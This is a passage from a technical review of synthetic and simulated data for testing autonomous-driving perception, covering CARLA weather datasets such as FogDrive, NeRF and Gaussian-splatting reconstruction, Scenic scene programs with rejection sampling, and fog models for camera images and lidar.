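Gaidon and colleagues recreated five drives from KITTI, a standard set of recordings from the German city of Karlsruhe, and moved a virtual camera along the real car's path. This gave them paired data, meaning a real and a synthetic version of the same scene from the same viewpoint. Two programs that track cars from frame to frame scored 81.7% and 85.9% on the real videos and 82.2% and 86.0% on the copies. The team had chosen the trackers' settings partly to bring the real and synthetic scores together, which makes the close match less impressive. For one tracker, a measure of how tightly the boxes fitted differed more, at 85.7% on the real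 videos and 78.9% on the copies. Researchers still use such pairs. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), for example, compares real KITTI frames with frames from the successor dataset, Virtual KITTI 2.

In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) tested whether game images could replace real ones altogether. They also took their images from Grand Theft Auto V, pausing the game to capture the same moment in up to five kinds of weather. They trained one car detector on game images alone and another on 2,975 real Cityscapes images, then tested both on 7,481 real KITTI images. A box counted as a match only if its IoU was at least 0.7.

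| Training images | AP, easy cars | AP, moderate | AP, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,975 real | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 game | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 50,000 game | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 200,000 game | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Each game image helped the detector less than a real one, since training on 10,000 game images gave worse results than training on 2,975 photographs. The larger game sets did better than the photographs, and they could be that large because labelling them took almost no effort. The comparison may slightly favour the game images, because the Cityscapes boxes came from coarse outlines and the test required a tight fit. KITTI is mostly sunny, so the result does not show that game images of fog or darkness help a detector in those conditions on real roads.

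Dosovitskiy and colleagues built CARLA because commercial games give researchers little control over the scene or the sensors. Developers can use a script to set the weather, the traffic and the position of each camera in CARLA. Several current datasets that vary the weather systematically were generated with CARLA.

### Datasets with controlled weather

Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) used CARLA to render *SHIFT*, a dataset of 2.5 million labelled frames from more than 70 hours of driving. They spread 4,250 sequences evenly over every combination of weather, time of day and traffic density. In another 600 sequences, the conditions change during the drive, for example from clear air to fog.

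A detector trained only on clear days in SHIFT reached an mAP of 0.47 on clear days, 0.41 in rain, 0.21 in fog and 0.15 at night. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern of losses on BDD100K, a large set of real recordings. The results for the two datasets were less alike when they measured how far a segmentation model's confidence differed from its accuracy. In rain, the average difference was 64% on SHIFT and 8% on BDD100K. SHIFT's rain is therefore either much heavier than BDD100K's or unlike real rain in some way that confuses the model.

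Karvat and Givigi (2024), in *Adver-City*, used US crash statistics to pick five road layouts where poor visibility often contributes to fatal crashes. They rendered each in 11 combinations of weather and light, with sparse and dense traffic, producing 110 scenarios and 24,087 frames. They then tested car detectors trained on another CARLA dataset with only clear weather. Averaged over day, night and both traffic densities, the AP of a detector using lidar and cameras fell from 0.43 in clear weather to 0.37 in foggy heavy rain, while that of a lidar-only detector fell from 0.49 to 0.48. Real fog and rain degrade lidar severely, so the small drop with lidar alone suggests that the simulation barely models this effect, and a developer relying on these results would trust lidar far too much.

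### FogDrive and its graded fog

*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) addresses this problem by adding fog to the lidar scans as well as the images. The July 2026 dataset has 666 scenes of 20 seconds, half of them at night, set in six CARLA towns. Each of its 132,996 frames comes in four versions that differ only in fog, one clear and three with visibilities (MOR) of about 165, 100 and 50 m. The team rendered the clear version and computed the fog from the simulator's exact distances, using the kind of physical model that other groups apply to real recordings. They left the radar data unchanged because fog barely weakens radar waves about 4 mm long.

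A vehicle within 100 m gets a label if at least five lidar points hit it. Panwar and colleagues checked the labels against images in which CARLA colours every vehicle pixel. The labels covered at least 99% of vehicles within about 40 m but 88% overall, because distant vehicles often return too few points.

In the main camera experiment, the team trained a detector on clear images and tested it on foggy ones, with and without first running a dehazing program. They also trained a separate detector on each level of fog. The clear-trained detector had an mAP of 0.69 on clear images.

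| Visibility of test images | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear images, best dehazer | Trained on the same fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 100 m | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 50 m | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

Training on foggy images worked much better than removing the fog. The dehazer that restored images most faithfully was no better for detection than a simple 2009 method that mainly increases contrast, so a realistic-looking image isn't necessarily the most useful one.

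The 0.72 at 100 m is odd because a detector trained for fog did better in fog than its counterpart did in clear air. Panwar and colleagues explain that fog hides background clutter but leaves all the labelled vehicles visible. The lack of sensor noise in their camera fog formula may also contribute, since a car with 5% of its contrast left keeps a clean outline that a real camera at night might lose. The test scenes also come from the same six towns as the training scenes and use the same vehicle models, which makes the test easier than one in a new city would be.

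The team's other results are weaker evidence. For detectors that use lidar, training on mixed fog levels beat training on a single level in five of six comparisons, but by 0.03 or less. Differences of that size could arise by chance, because the team chose the best version of each detector by its score on the test scenes. Adding radar raised mAP by about 0.01 at every fog level. Real radar might help more, since CARLA does not simulate radar cross-section and the forward radar covers only 43% of the labelled vehicles in range. However, the version with radar also trained for more rounds, which may account for some of the gain.

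FogDrive has no labelled pedestrians, cyclists or motorcycles, so it can't fill gaps such as pedestrians on foggy nights. Panwar and colleagues plan to add them in a later release. They did not test on real fog and advise users to check results against real measurements.

### Rebuilding a recorded drive in 3D

Artists need a long time to build a virtual street, and the result still looks like a game. Reconstruction avoids this by building the 3D scene from recordings. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network trained on images of one place. It outputs a colour and a density for any point in space and any viewing direction. To draw a pixel, the program samples points along the line of sight and adds up their colours, giving more weight to dense points with nothing in front of them. Training adjusts the network until the drawn images match the recorded ones.

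Gaussian splatting uses many translucent blobs instead, each with its own position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. The graphics card projects them straight onto the image, which is much faster. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (Zeng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator for the delivery vehicles of Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company. The simulator draws 47 frames a second, compared with one frame every five seconds for a NeRF method on the same recordings. It also models fisheye lenses and the pattern of missing returns in lidar scans.

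A developer can edit a reconstructed scene if the program stores moving objects separately from the background, as *Real2Sim* (2026) does. Zeng and colleagues built a library of 143 cars and 47 other objects that they can insert into any scene. Each object's 3D box moves with it and serves as its label. They used the library to make training data for obstacles that their vehicles rarely meet. On real validation data, recall rose from 37% to 69% for hanging chains and from 12% to 31% for signboards, while precision over all obstacles fell from 87.8% to 86.5%.

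Reconstructed images can also affect how a whole driving system performs. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a system given CARLA's own camera images never completed its route. With images from Gaussian splatting, it completed the route in every run and steered much as it had on the real road. The test included only three runs with each type of image.

### Detectors on original and reconstructed frames

In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) measured how detectors trained on real images respond to reconstructed ones. They rebuilt 111 scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with a NeRF method called NeuRAD. They held back some frames, rendered the same views from the reconstruction, and ran three 3D object detectors on both the real and rendered images.

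| Detector | mAP, original frames | mAP, reconstructed frames | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 0.32 | 0.14 | 58% |
| PETR | 0.39 | 0.20 | 48% |
| BEVFormer | 0.38 | 0.29 | 24% |

These losses are large given that the views lay between recorded images and so were easy to reconstruct. Most of the detectors' errors were missed objects or false detections, and the boxes around correctly detected objects stayed fairly accurate. A network that maps lanes and road edges lost only 16%, probably because NeuRAD renders the fixed parts of a scene better than the moving ones. It treats every road user as a rigid body, which suits cars but not walking pedestrians.

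Other studies found smaller gaps. In *NeuroNCAP* (2024), the driving model UniAD detected objects equally well in real and rendered versions of 14 nuScenes sequences, while another model, VAD, scored about 3 points lower on the rendered versions, on a 100-point scale. In *UniSim* (2023), a BEVFormer detector trained only on simulated data did better on real images than one trained on all the real data. Fidelity evidently depends on the detector and the scenes as well as the renderer, so a developer has to measure it for the system being tested.

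The images get worse when the virtual car leaves the recorded path. Lindström and colleagues tested a BEVFormer that they had first trained to tolerate NeRF errors. When they moved the viewpoint 2 m sideways, its mAP on the rendered views fell from 0.32 to 0.27, though part of the drop may come from the unusual position on the road. Zeng and colleagues compared their rendered images with real ones from the neighbouring lane. The typical error per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, was about 12 along the recorded path and about 32 one lane over, where they had a smaller set of drives. Using a generative model to fill in the missing parts reduced the error one lane over to about 24.

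### Changing the weather in a reconstruction

In CARLA, a developer can turn day into night by lowering the sun. A reconstructed scene has no such setting, because its colours combine each surface's reflectance with the light that fell on it during recording. Darkening the whole image leaves midday shadows on the road and the street lamps off. Relighting the scene properly requires separating reflectance from light, and the recording rarely contains enough information to do so.

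*DriveEnv-NeRF* (2024) describes a partial remedy, in which the network learns a short code for each recorded image's appearance. A developer can then switch codes to change the lighting. This works best when the recordings already include the desired conditions, so it helps least with conditions missing from the dataset.

Bad weather also degrades the recording the program uses to build the scene. Lindström and colleagues excluded all night and heavy-rain scenes because no neural renderer for driving could then handle lens flare or spray. Their fidelity figures therefore apply only to daytime scenes without heavy rain, and the gap for a wet night is unknown.

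### Where rendering breaks down

Rain is harder to render than fog because, as well as changing the air, it makes the road reflective, causes passing lorries to throw up spray, and leaves drops on the lens that bend the light. Virtual KITTI draws falling rain as simple particles and leaves out drops on the lens. Its fog lowered the two trackers' accuracy by 45 and 57 points, but its heavy rain lowered it by only 8 and 12. Real rain may also harm tracking less than fog does, but a tracker that loses 8 points in this simulated rain could lose far more behind a wet lens. Dirt and snow on the sensor cause similar problems, and Bijelic and colleagues had to discard real frames because of them.

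Engineers who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, also complained that materials, reflections, shadows and sensor behaviour were hard or expensive to simulate. Some simulators were good enough to test path planning but not perception.

Another weakness is the small number of assets. FogDrive has 37 vehicle models, and its front-camera data alone contains about 300,000 labelled vehicles, or roughly 8,000 per model. Changing the paint or weather doesn't change the vehicles' shapes, so a detector can learn those shapes and do well on the test scenes without learning much about cars in general.

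Finally, most simulated sensors leave out faults that real sensors have. *VisionSIM* (2026) models some of them, including glare in lidar that measures the flight time of single photons. A very bright return can bounce between the lens and the detector and leave ghost points in the scan. In one example, a pedestrian walks across the sensor's view while it is still collecting photons, and the blur causes an error of more than 3 m in her measured distance. A simulator that computes each distance from one ideal ray would miss this error. A program can fit *VisionSIM*'s settings to real captures by adjusting them until the simulated measurements match.

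## Writing scenes as probability distributions

A renderer needs an exact position, model and colour for every object, which would be tedious to specify by hand for 10,000 images. Developers instead use procedural generation, in which they write rules and a program randomly chooses the details of each scene within them. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue et al., 2019) explains that the rules are necessary because if a program placed 12 cars uniformly at random, some would face sideways or backwards and some would overlap.

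### From random scenes to learned ones

Some researchers accept such scenes on purpose. Domain randomization varies textures, lights and positions far beyond realistic ranges, in the hope that a detector will treat the real world as one more variation. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) reports that a network trained only on simulated images with unrealistic textures located real objects to within 1.5 cm.

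Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, tried the method on cars. Their program placed up to 14 cars in front of a random photograph, gave them random textures and lighting, and added floating cones and spheres so that the detector would learn to ignore clutter. They trained three detectors on 100,000 of these images and, separately, on 2,500 from Virtual KITTI, then tested them on 500 real KITTI images. Two detectors did better with the random images. The third, which was the best overall, reached an AP of 0.78 with them and 0.80 with Virtual KITTI. Because the random set was 40 times larger, the result shows only that a large number of unrealistic images, which cost very little to make, can be as useful as a much smaller number of realistic ones.

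Cars floating at random angles teach a detector nothing about where cars usually appear. This matters most for distant or half-hidden cars, which fill so few pixels that the detector has to rely on their surroundings. Structured domain randomization, from Prakash, Boochoon and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Domain Randomization*, draws each scene in stages:

P(scene) = P(scenario) × P(settings | scenario) × P(lanes and verges | settings) × P(objects | lanes and verges).

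The scenario might be a four-lane suburban road with a pavement. The settings include the position of the sun and the curve of the road. The program then puts vehicles in the lanes and pedestrians on the pavement, still in random numbers and colours. Prakash and colleagues trained the same detector on several synthetic datasets and tested it on about 7,500 real KITTI images, with a match requiring an IoU of 0.7:

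| Training images | AP, easy cars | AP, moderate | AP, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000, domain randomization | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 25,000, structured | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 200,000 from *Driving in the Matrix* | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The structured images more than doubled AP on hard cars. Placement may not account for the whole gain, because the unstructured images also had random photographs as textures and backgrounds.

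With both methods, a person sets the range of each parameter. *Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash et al., 2019) describes this as tedious and error-prone, and learns the settings from real images instead. It starts with scenes drawn from hand-written rules. A neural network then adjusts attributes such as the position and angle of each car to make the rendered images statistically closer to the real ones. If some of the real images have labels, the network can also learn to raise the score of a detector trained on the rendered images. On real KITTI images, this increased AP from 0.64 to 0.67 for easy cars and from 0.62 to 0.66 for hard ones, with a match requiring an IoU of only 0.5.

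These gains are modest. Kar and colleagues started from a simplified version of Prakash and colleagues' rules that left out junctions and side roads. The two teams used different detectors and matching rules, so their scores don't show whether learning the settings helps more than writing more detailed rules. Meta-Sim also learned a shortcut in some crowded scenes, where it hid a surplus car by placing it exactly inside another one.

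Meta-Sim also has a more basic limitation for filling coverage gaps. It makes scenes more like the real images it learns from, so if those include no fog at night, its training does not steer it toward producing any. *Active Generative Simulation* (2026), a robotics paper, describes a newer system that learns which simulated data will most help a robot with its task. It too works only within parameters the user lists. In its real-world tests, the simulated background and lighting did not match the real ones because they were not among those parameters.

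### A program for a half-hidden car

Fremont and colleagues created Scenic, a programming language for writing such rules. A Scenic program describes a probability distribution over scenes, and each run draws one scene from it. The program below produces rainy midnight scenes in which one car partly hides another. It is adapted from two of their programs, with three lines added at the end to show more of the language.

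```
model scenic.simulators.gta.model
param weather = 'RAIN'
param time = 0          # minutes after midnight

tilt = Range(-10, 10) deg
ego  = Car with roadDeviation tilt
near = Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(tilt)

side = Uniform(-1, 1) * Range(1.25, 2.75)
far  = Car beyond near by (side, Range(4, 10)),
           with roadDeviation resample(tilt)

require (distance to far) < 40
require[0.8] (distance to near) < 20
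mutate far by 0.2
```

The first line loads the roads and car models of Grand Theft Auto V, the simulator used here. The two `param` lines set the weather and the time. Scenic only passes these values to the simulator, which determines how realistic the rain is.

The distribution `Range(-10, 10)` picks any number between −10 and 10 with equal probability, and the distribution `Uniform(-1, 1)` picks either −1 or 1. The camera car, `ego`, therefore points up to 10° away from the direction of the road. The program doesn't specify its position, so Scenic uses the default, a random point on a road. `resample` gives each of the other cars its own angle. Without it, all three would deviate by the same amount.

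Phrases such as `visible` and `beyond near by` are specifiers, which set an object's properties. `visible` puts the nearer car at a random point in the camera's view. `beyond` puts the second car 4 to 10 m behind the first, as seen from the camera, and 1.25 to 2.75 m to its left or right. Scenic calculates the coordinates itself and works out the order in which to apply the specifiers. For example, it has to determine a car's position before it can look up the direction of the road there.

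A hard requirement, such as the one that keeps the farther car within 40 m, must hold in every scene. Scenic's default hard requirements are that objects lie inside the permitted area, do not intersect, and are visible from the camera car. A soft requirement must hold with at least a stated probability. For example, the nearer car must be within 20 m in at least 80% of scenes.

The last line is a mutation, which adds normally distributed noise to the second car before Scenic checks the requirements. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m in each direction and 1° in angle. Mutation is most useful when a developer has copied a single scene from a recording and wants many slight variations.

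### Conditioning and rejection

The requirements change the distribution. If R is the event that a scene meets all the hard ones, then

P(scene | R) = P(scene) / P(R)

for scenes that meet them, and zero for the rest. If a program draws x uniformly between 0 and 1 and requires x > 0.5, for example, x is uniform between 0.5 and 1.

Conditioning can have unintended side effects. The program above samples the nearer car's position from anywhere in the camera's view, then rejects the scene if the car is not on a road. On a narrow lane, most of the view is verge, so most attempts fail. The accepted scenes will therefore contain more wide roads and junctions than the scenes initially sampled, even though the program does not specify road width.

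Scenic draws from this distribution by rejection sampling. It generates a scene, checks the requirements and starts again if any of them fails. *Scene Generation*, a page of Scenic's documentation, explains that the tool decides whether to enforce each soft requirement before the first attempt and keeps to that decision after a rejection. Suppose 30% of otherwise valid scenes have the nearer car within 20 m. The tool enforces the requirement 80% of the time, and 30% of the remaining scenes meet it anyway, so 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 86% of scenes meet it. If the tool made a new decision after each rejection, the share would be 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2) = 68%, below the required minimum of 80%.

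Rejection sampling gives exactly the right distribution, but it takes 1/P(R) attempts on average, which is slow when few scenes qualify. To reduce that number, Scenic first uses geometry to prune the space it samples from. A car 1.8 m wide cannot have its centre within 0.9 m of the road's edge, so on a road 6 m wide Scenic samples only from the middle 4.2 m. If a program requires an oncoming car within a certain distance, Scenic can discard stretches of road with no opposing lane that close. If it requires three lanes of traffic side by side, Scenic can discard most narrow roads. None of these steps removes a valid scene. Fremont and colleagues report that pruning could cut the number of samples needed by a factor of three or more, and that every reasonable program they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds, per scene.

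That speed is roughly 100 attempts a second. If three independent requirements each held in 5% of scenes, only one scene in 8,000 would meet all three, and finding it would take about 80 seconds. Finding enough scenes for a training set of 4,000 images would take more than three days, not counting rendering. If the requirements contradict each other, the search never succeeds, so the tool has a default limit on attempts. It's usually better to construct the desired arrangement directly, as `beyond` does, than to place cars at random and wait for two to line up. Rain at midnight needs no extra attempts, because the program sets both values directly.

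### Tests with squeezeDet

Fremont and colleagues tested Scenic on squeezeDet, a detector designed for driving, using Grand Theft Auto V to render the scenes. They trained the detector on 4,000 images of one to four cars in mixed weather and at various times of day, then wrote separate programs for good and bad conditions.

| Test scenes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed conditions | 83.1% | 92.6% |
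| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rainy | 72.8% | 92.8% |

The detector drew more false boxes on rainy nights than in mixed conditions, but missed hardly any more cars. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set had too few rainy nights, which is plausible, but they did not test this by adding more. The programs changed the light and the weather together, so the effect of darkness can't be separated from that of rain.

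In another experiment, they trained the detector on 5,000 images from *Driving in the Matrix*, then retrained it with 250 of them (5%) replaced by scenes of one car partly hiding another. They repeated the training eight times with different replacements. Precision on overlapping cars rose on average from 62.8% to 68.9%. On images like the originals, precision barely changed, from 72.9% to 73.1%, and recall did not change.

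The new training images and the overlap test images came from the same program, so the detector may have learned the look of that program's scenes as well as how to handle overlap. A second comparison largely rules this out as the whole explanation. Fremont and colleagues generated 1,000 ordinary two-car images with Scenic and replaced some of them with overlap images from the same game:

| Share of overlap images | Recall, ordinary two-car scenes | Recall, overlap scenes |
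|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.7% | 82.1% |
| 10% | 96.2% | 86.9% |
| 20% | 96.0% | 89.7% |
| 30% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

Most of the gain came from the first 20%. Over-representing a hard case improved results on that case and did no visible harm on others, at least up to 30%.

All the test images in these experiments were rendered. Fremont and colleagues chose *Driving in the Matrix* as their baseline because it had produced good results on real photographs, but they did not check whether the overlap images also improved results on photographs. The Scenic images also used only 13 car models.

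### Nine variations on one mistake

A program can also help explain a single failure. SqueezeDet reported three cars in one image of a single car seen from behind at a slight angle, a precision of 33.3%. Fremont and colleagues wrote nine programs that each kept some features of the scene and varied others, and generated 150 images from each. Recall was at least 98.6% for every program.

| What varied | Precision |
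|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Small changes to position and angle | 62.8% |
| Position, but close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| Position and angle | 67.5% |
| Background, model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, but close and at the same apparent angle | 52.4% |
| Position and model, but close to the camera | 58.6% |

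Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed. The table also shows that varying one thing at a time can mislead. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%, which makes the original car look like the main cause. When the background was changed as well, precision was only 61.3%, so the original background seems to have been easy for most cars.

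They then replaced 10% of the original 4,000 training images with new scenes of cars close to the camera. Precision on a general test set rose from 82.9% to 87.4%, while recall fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. A narrower program, which also kept the viewing angle shallow, raised precision only to 84.0%. Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image lowered precision to 78.7%. No variation between training runs is reported, so the smaller differences may be chance. Still, the pattern fits the digit experiments by Cody and colleagues, in which adding images from a whole region helped more than adding only the missing cases.

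### Searching for failures automatically

Writing nine programs by hand takes time and good guesses. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues automated part of this work in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (2019). Their method compares scenes where a detector succeeded with scenes where it failed, extracts short rules that separate the two, and uses those rules to narrow the Scenic program. The narrowed program can generate scenes where the detector fails far more often, or far less often. A developer could use the first kind of scene for retraining and the second to describe where the detector works well.

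VerifAI, a toolkit that works with Scenic, searches for failures while simulations are running. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) describes its main function as falsification, a systematic search for inputs that make a system break a stated rule. The tool scores each run by how close it came to breaking the rule. If a car must stay more than 5 m from another, a closest approach of 7 m would score 2 and one of 4 m would score −1. Some of VerifAI's samplers use earlier scores to choose the next scenes, moving the distribution towards values that tend to cause failures.

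In an extended version of *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI to test a driving program in CARLA. The program had to turn right at a junction while another car ran a red light. The junction, the other car's speed and the timing of the lights varied at random. In 2,000 runs on each of two maps, the program broke the 5 m rule in about 21% and 17% of cases. Failures were most frequent at junctions between four-lane roads with a turning radius of about 6.5 m. The program read the positions of other cars directly from the simulator, so the test did not evaluate perception. Researchers have also used Scenic and a flight simulator to test a Boeing aircraft navigation system that relies on machine learning.

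### Movement, hidden objects and real recordings

The red-light test needed moving cars, which the 2019 version of Scenic could not describe. In the extended version, an author can give each road user a behaviour, such as following a lane and braking whenever an object comes within 5 m. Requirements can also apply over time, so an author can, for example, discard every simulation in which two particular cars are ever visible at once.

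Until version 3.0, Scenic treated objects as flat boxes and ignored anything between them and the camera. In the half-hidden car program, it would therefore accept a scene in which the nearer car hid the other completely. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues point out in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023) that this can also produce wrong labels, which developers previously had to remove by hand. Scenic 3.0 uses full 3D shapes and traces rays from the camera to check which objects are visible. In one of their examples, a car approaches a junction behind buildings and must stay out of sight until it is less than 75 m away. The older version would have labelled that car as visible while a building still hid it.

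Programs can also help developers find real data. A Scenic scene is a list of objects with positions and properties, much like the labels on a real recording. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (2021) uses this similarity to search labelled recordings for scenes that match a program. A developer who has generated 1,000 half-hidden cars could look for real examples of the same arrangement and test the detector on those too. The method covers only static scenes, and the recordings must have labels for everything the program specifies. For the rarest conditions, the search may find no matches, which confirms the gap in the real data.

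### Language models as authors

Most safety engineers do not know Scenic, so researchers have begun using language models to write the programs. *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) gives OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder a few example scripts and a description of the desired scene, and asks them for a Scenic script that runs in CARLA. The paper modifies the approach of an earlier system, ChatScene, to produce collisions, because ChatScene mostly produced near misses.

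*ScenicRules* (2026) prompts a model to turn one-paragraph descriptions of reported collisions into Scenic programs. The prompt explains Scenic's structure and syntax and includes several pairs of descriptions and finished programs. Most of the programs followed the language closely, but minor errors remained, especially in complicated spatial relations and behaviours. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) adds retrieval of relevant reference material and generates the scenario in repeated rounds.

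Spatial errors are a particular concern because a faulty program may still run. If a model puts a pedestrian behind a parked van instead of in front of it, the simulator will render the scene and label it correctly, but the dataset will still lack the intended case. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a developer should still look at a sample of the images from each program. The developer should also check the ranges, because the model may have to turn a vague phrase from a collision report, such as a car "close behind" a lorry, into a distance that could be 2 m or 20 m.

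### Sampled frequencies and road frequencies

The ranges affect every result averaged over the scenes, whoever chooses them. The 21% failure rate in the red-light test is a share of the simulations that Fremont and colleagues chose to run. It does not show how often the driving program would fail at real junctions, even those where somebody runs a red light. If VerifAI steers the search towards failures, the rate is even less informative, because the search is then designed to find as many failures as possible.

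The same problem applies to detectors. Suppose a detector finds 90% of half-hidden cars that are 4 to 7 m behind the car in front, and 60% of those 7 to 10 m behind. If a program's accepted scenes are split evenly between the two ranges, measured recall will be 75%. If nine in ten such cars on real roads are in the closer range, recall on real roads would be 87%. A developer can correct the figure by reweighting the scenes, but this requires knowing how often each distance occurs on real roads at night in the rain, and the dataset lacks the recordings that would provide this information.

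Reweighting also can't recover scenes that the program never draws. In the program above, the nearer car always points within 10° of the road's direction, so the program will never generate a scene where that car has spun sideways across the lane.

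## Computing fog, rain and snow onto real recordings

Weather augmentation adds computed fog, rain or snow to real recordings, so the buildings, the pedestrians and the camera's flaws are real. A scene program can place a car anywhere, but the street around it is rendered too. Most research on weather augmentation has focused on fog, which a short formula describes fairly well.

### Fog in a camera image

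As before, a fraction t = exp(−βd) of an object's light survives a path of d metres through fog, with β ≈ 3/MOR. Fog also scatters daylight into the lens. To find this scattered light, or airlight, take a thin slice of fog at distance x. It sends an amount βA dx towards the camera, where A is the brightness of fog too thick to see through, and a fraction exp(−βx) of that arrives. Adding up all the slices between the camera and the object gives

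∫₀ᵈ βA exp(−βx) dx = A(1 − exp(−βd)) = A(1 − t).

If J is the pixel's value in the clear image, its value in fog is therefore

I = J t + A(1 − t).

This is Koschmieder's law, from 1924. For a visibility (MOR) of 150 m, β is 0.02 per metre. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat (J = 0.10) stands against a wall (J = 0.50), and the airlight is 0.80:

| Distance | Share of own light left | Coat | Wall | Difference |
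|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 50 m | 37% | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 100 m | 14% | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

The formula needs a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not contain. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, calculated distances from the Cityscapes street images, which were taken with paired cameras. These distances had errors and large holes, so the team divided each image into about 2,000 patches of similar colour, fitted a flat surface to every patch with enough good distances, and gave each remaining patch the surface of a similar patch nearby.

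Other teams fill in the gaps between lidar points. Mohamed and Huang tried one such program, Marigold-DC, for their 2026 pipeline, Clear2Fog. Its typical error was only 1.9 m within the scanner's range, but in one example it placed the sky 40 to 50 m away. With a visibility of 150 m, a blue sky at 45 m would keep 41% of its own light, when fog should hide it completely. They chose Depth Pro instead, a network that estimates distances from a single image. Its typical error was larger, at 3.9 m, but it placed the sky kilometres away. It also took 1.1 seconds per image instead of 25.7, so one graphics card could process 270,000 images in three and a half days rather than 80.

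The drawback is less accurate fog on nearby objects. Depth Pro's distances were off by about 15% on average, and at 50 m an error of that size would let 32% or 43% of the light from the pedestrian through the fog instead of 37%.

The airlight A is the other unknown. Programs usually estimate it from a pixel in the sky, so a recording made on a clear day gets blue fog. Real fog is grey because its droplets are large enough to scatter all colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang confirmed this by averaging the airlight in more than 2,000 real daytime fog images. Clear2Fog samples only pixels more than 1 km away, converts the colour to grey and limits its brightness to 0.64–0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1.

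### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats fog as equally thick everywhere. Real fog is patchy, which some programs imitate by varying β at random across the scene. Clear-weather images may also contain sharp shadows that would not exist in fog, and Clear2Fog leaves them in.

Night is the most serious omission. A single value of A makes sense when the whole sky lights the fog, but at night the light comes from lamps and headlights. Each lamp has a glow around it, and the car's own headlights brighten the fog in front of the camera. Clear2Fog's lower limit on brightness would fill a dark street with fog as bright as daytime fog. More complex formulas for night haze exist, but the standard one cannot add convincing fog to a clear night recording of a pedestrian.

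### Foggy Cityscapes and Multifog KITTI

Sakaridis and colleagues used the formula to create Foggy Cityscapes, which has versions with visibility of about 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 m. To avoid sunlit fog, they kept only 550 of the 3,475 images with detailed labels. For testing, they collected 101 real foggy images, about half taken with a phone around Zurich and the rest from the web.

A segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, reached a mean IoU of 34.9% on the real images. Further training on 498 of the synthetic images with a visibility of 300 m raised this to 37.8%. Training with a visibility of 150 m raised it only to 36.1%, probably because most of the real images show lighter fog. In a separate test on 33 real images, training with the lightest fog raised a detector's AP for cars from 0.31 to 0.35 but left its AP for people at 0.10.

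These gains were measured against the original networks. Networks given the same extra training on the same overcast scenes without fog might also have improved, so the gains can't all be credited to the fog.

The team also used 20,000 images without detailed labels. A network labelled each clear image, and the team reused those labels for the foggy copy, which shows exactly the same scene. A stronger segmentation network scored 44.3% before any training on fog, 46.3% after training on the 498 labelled images, and 49.7% with the other 20,000 added.

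Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, added fog to 25,000 rendered scenes instead of real recordings. Models trained on these scenes outperformed earlier approaches on real fog, and combining the scenes with the earlier data improved results further.

Mai, Duthon and colleagues (2021), in *3D Object Detection with SLS-Fusion Network in Foggy Weather Conditions*, added computed fog to both the images and the lidar scans of KITTI. Their dataset, Multifog KITTI, has 7,481 training frames with visibilities of 20 to 80 m. A 3D car detector trained on clear frames had an AP of 0.64 in clear air and 0.21 in the computed fog. Training on clear and foggy frames together raised its AP in fog to 0.48 but lowered its AP in clear air to 0.56. They tested only on their own computed fog, so the detector may have learned to handle that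 fog without improving in real fog.

### Fog in a lidar scan

Fog weakens a laser pulse and reflects part of it back, so a scanner can record a point where there is no object. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, simulate this by comparing the weakened return from the object with the return from the fog and keeping the stronger one.

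If the clear scan recorded an object at distance R with strength i, its return in fog has strength

i × exp(−2βR),

with a factor of 2 because the pulse crosses the fog twice. With a visibility of 50 m, an object 10 m away keeps 30% of its return and one 30 m away keeps 2.7%.

The fog's return is the sum of small reflections from all the fog between the scanner and the object. Distant fog contributes little because its reflections are weak by the time they reach the scanner. Fog right in front of the scanner also contributes little, because the laser and receiver are side by side and the beam has not yet entered the receiver's field of view. The fog's return is therefore strongest a few metres from the scanner.

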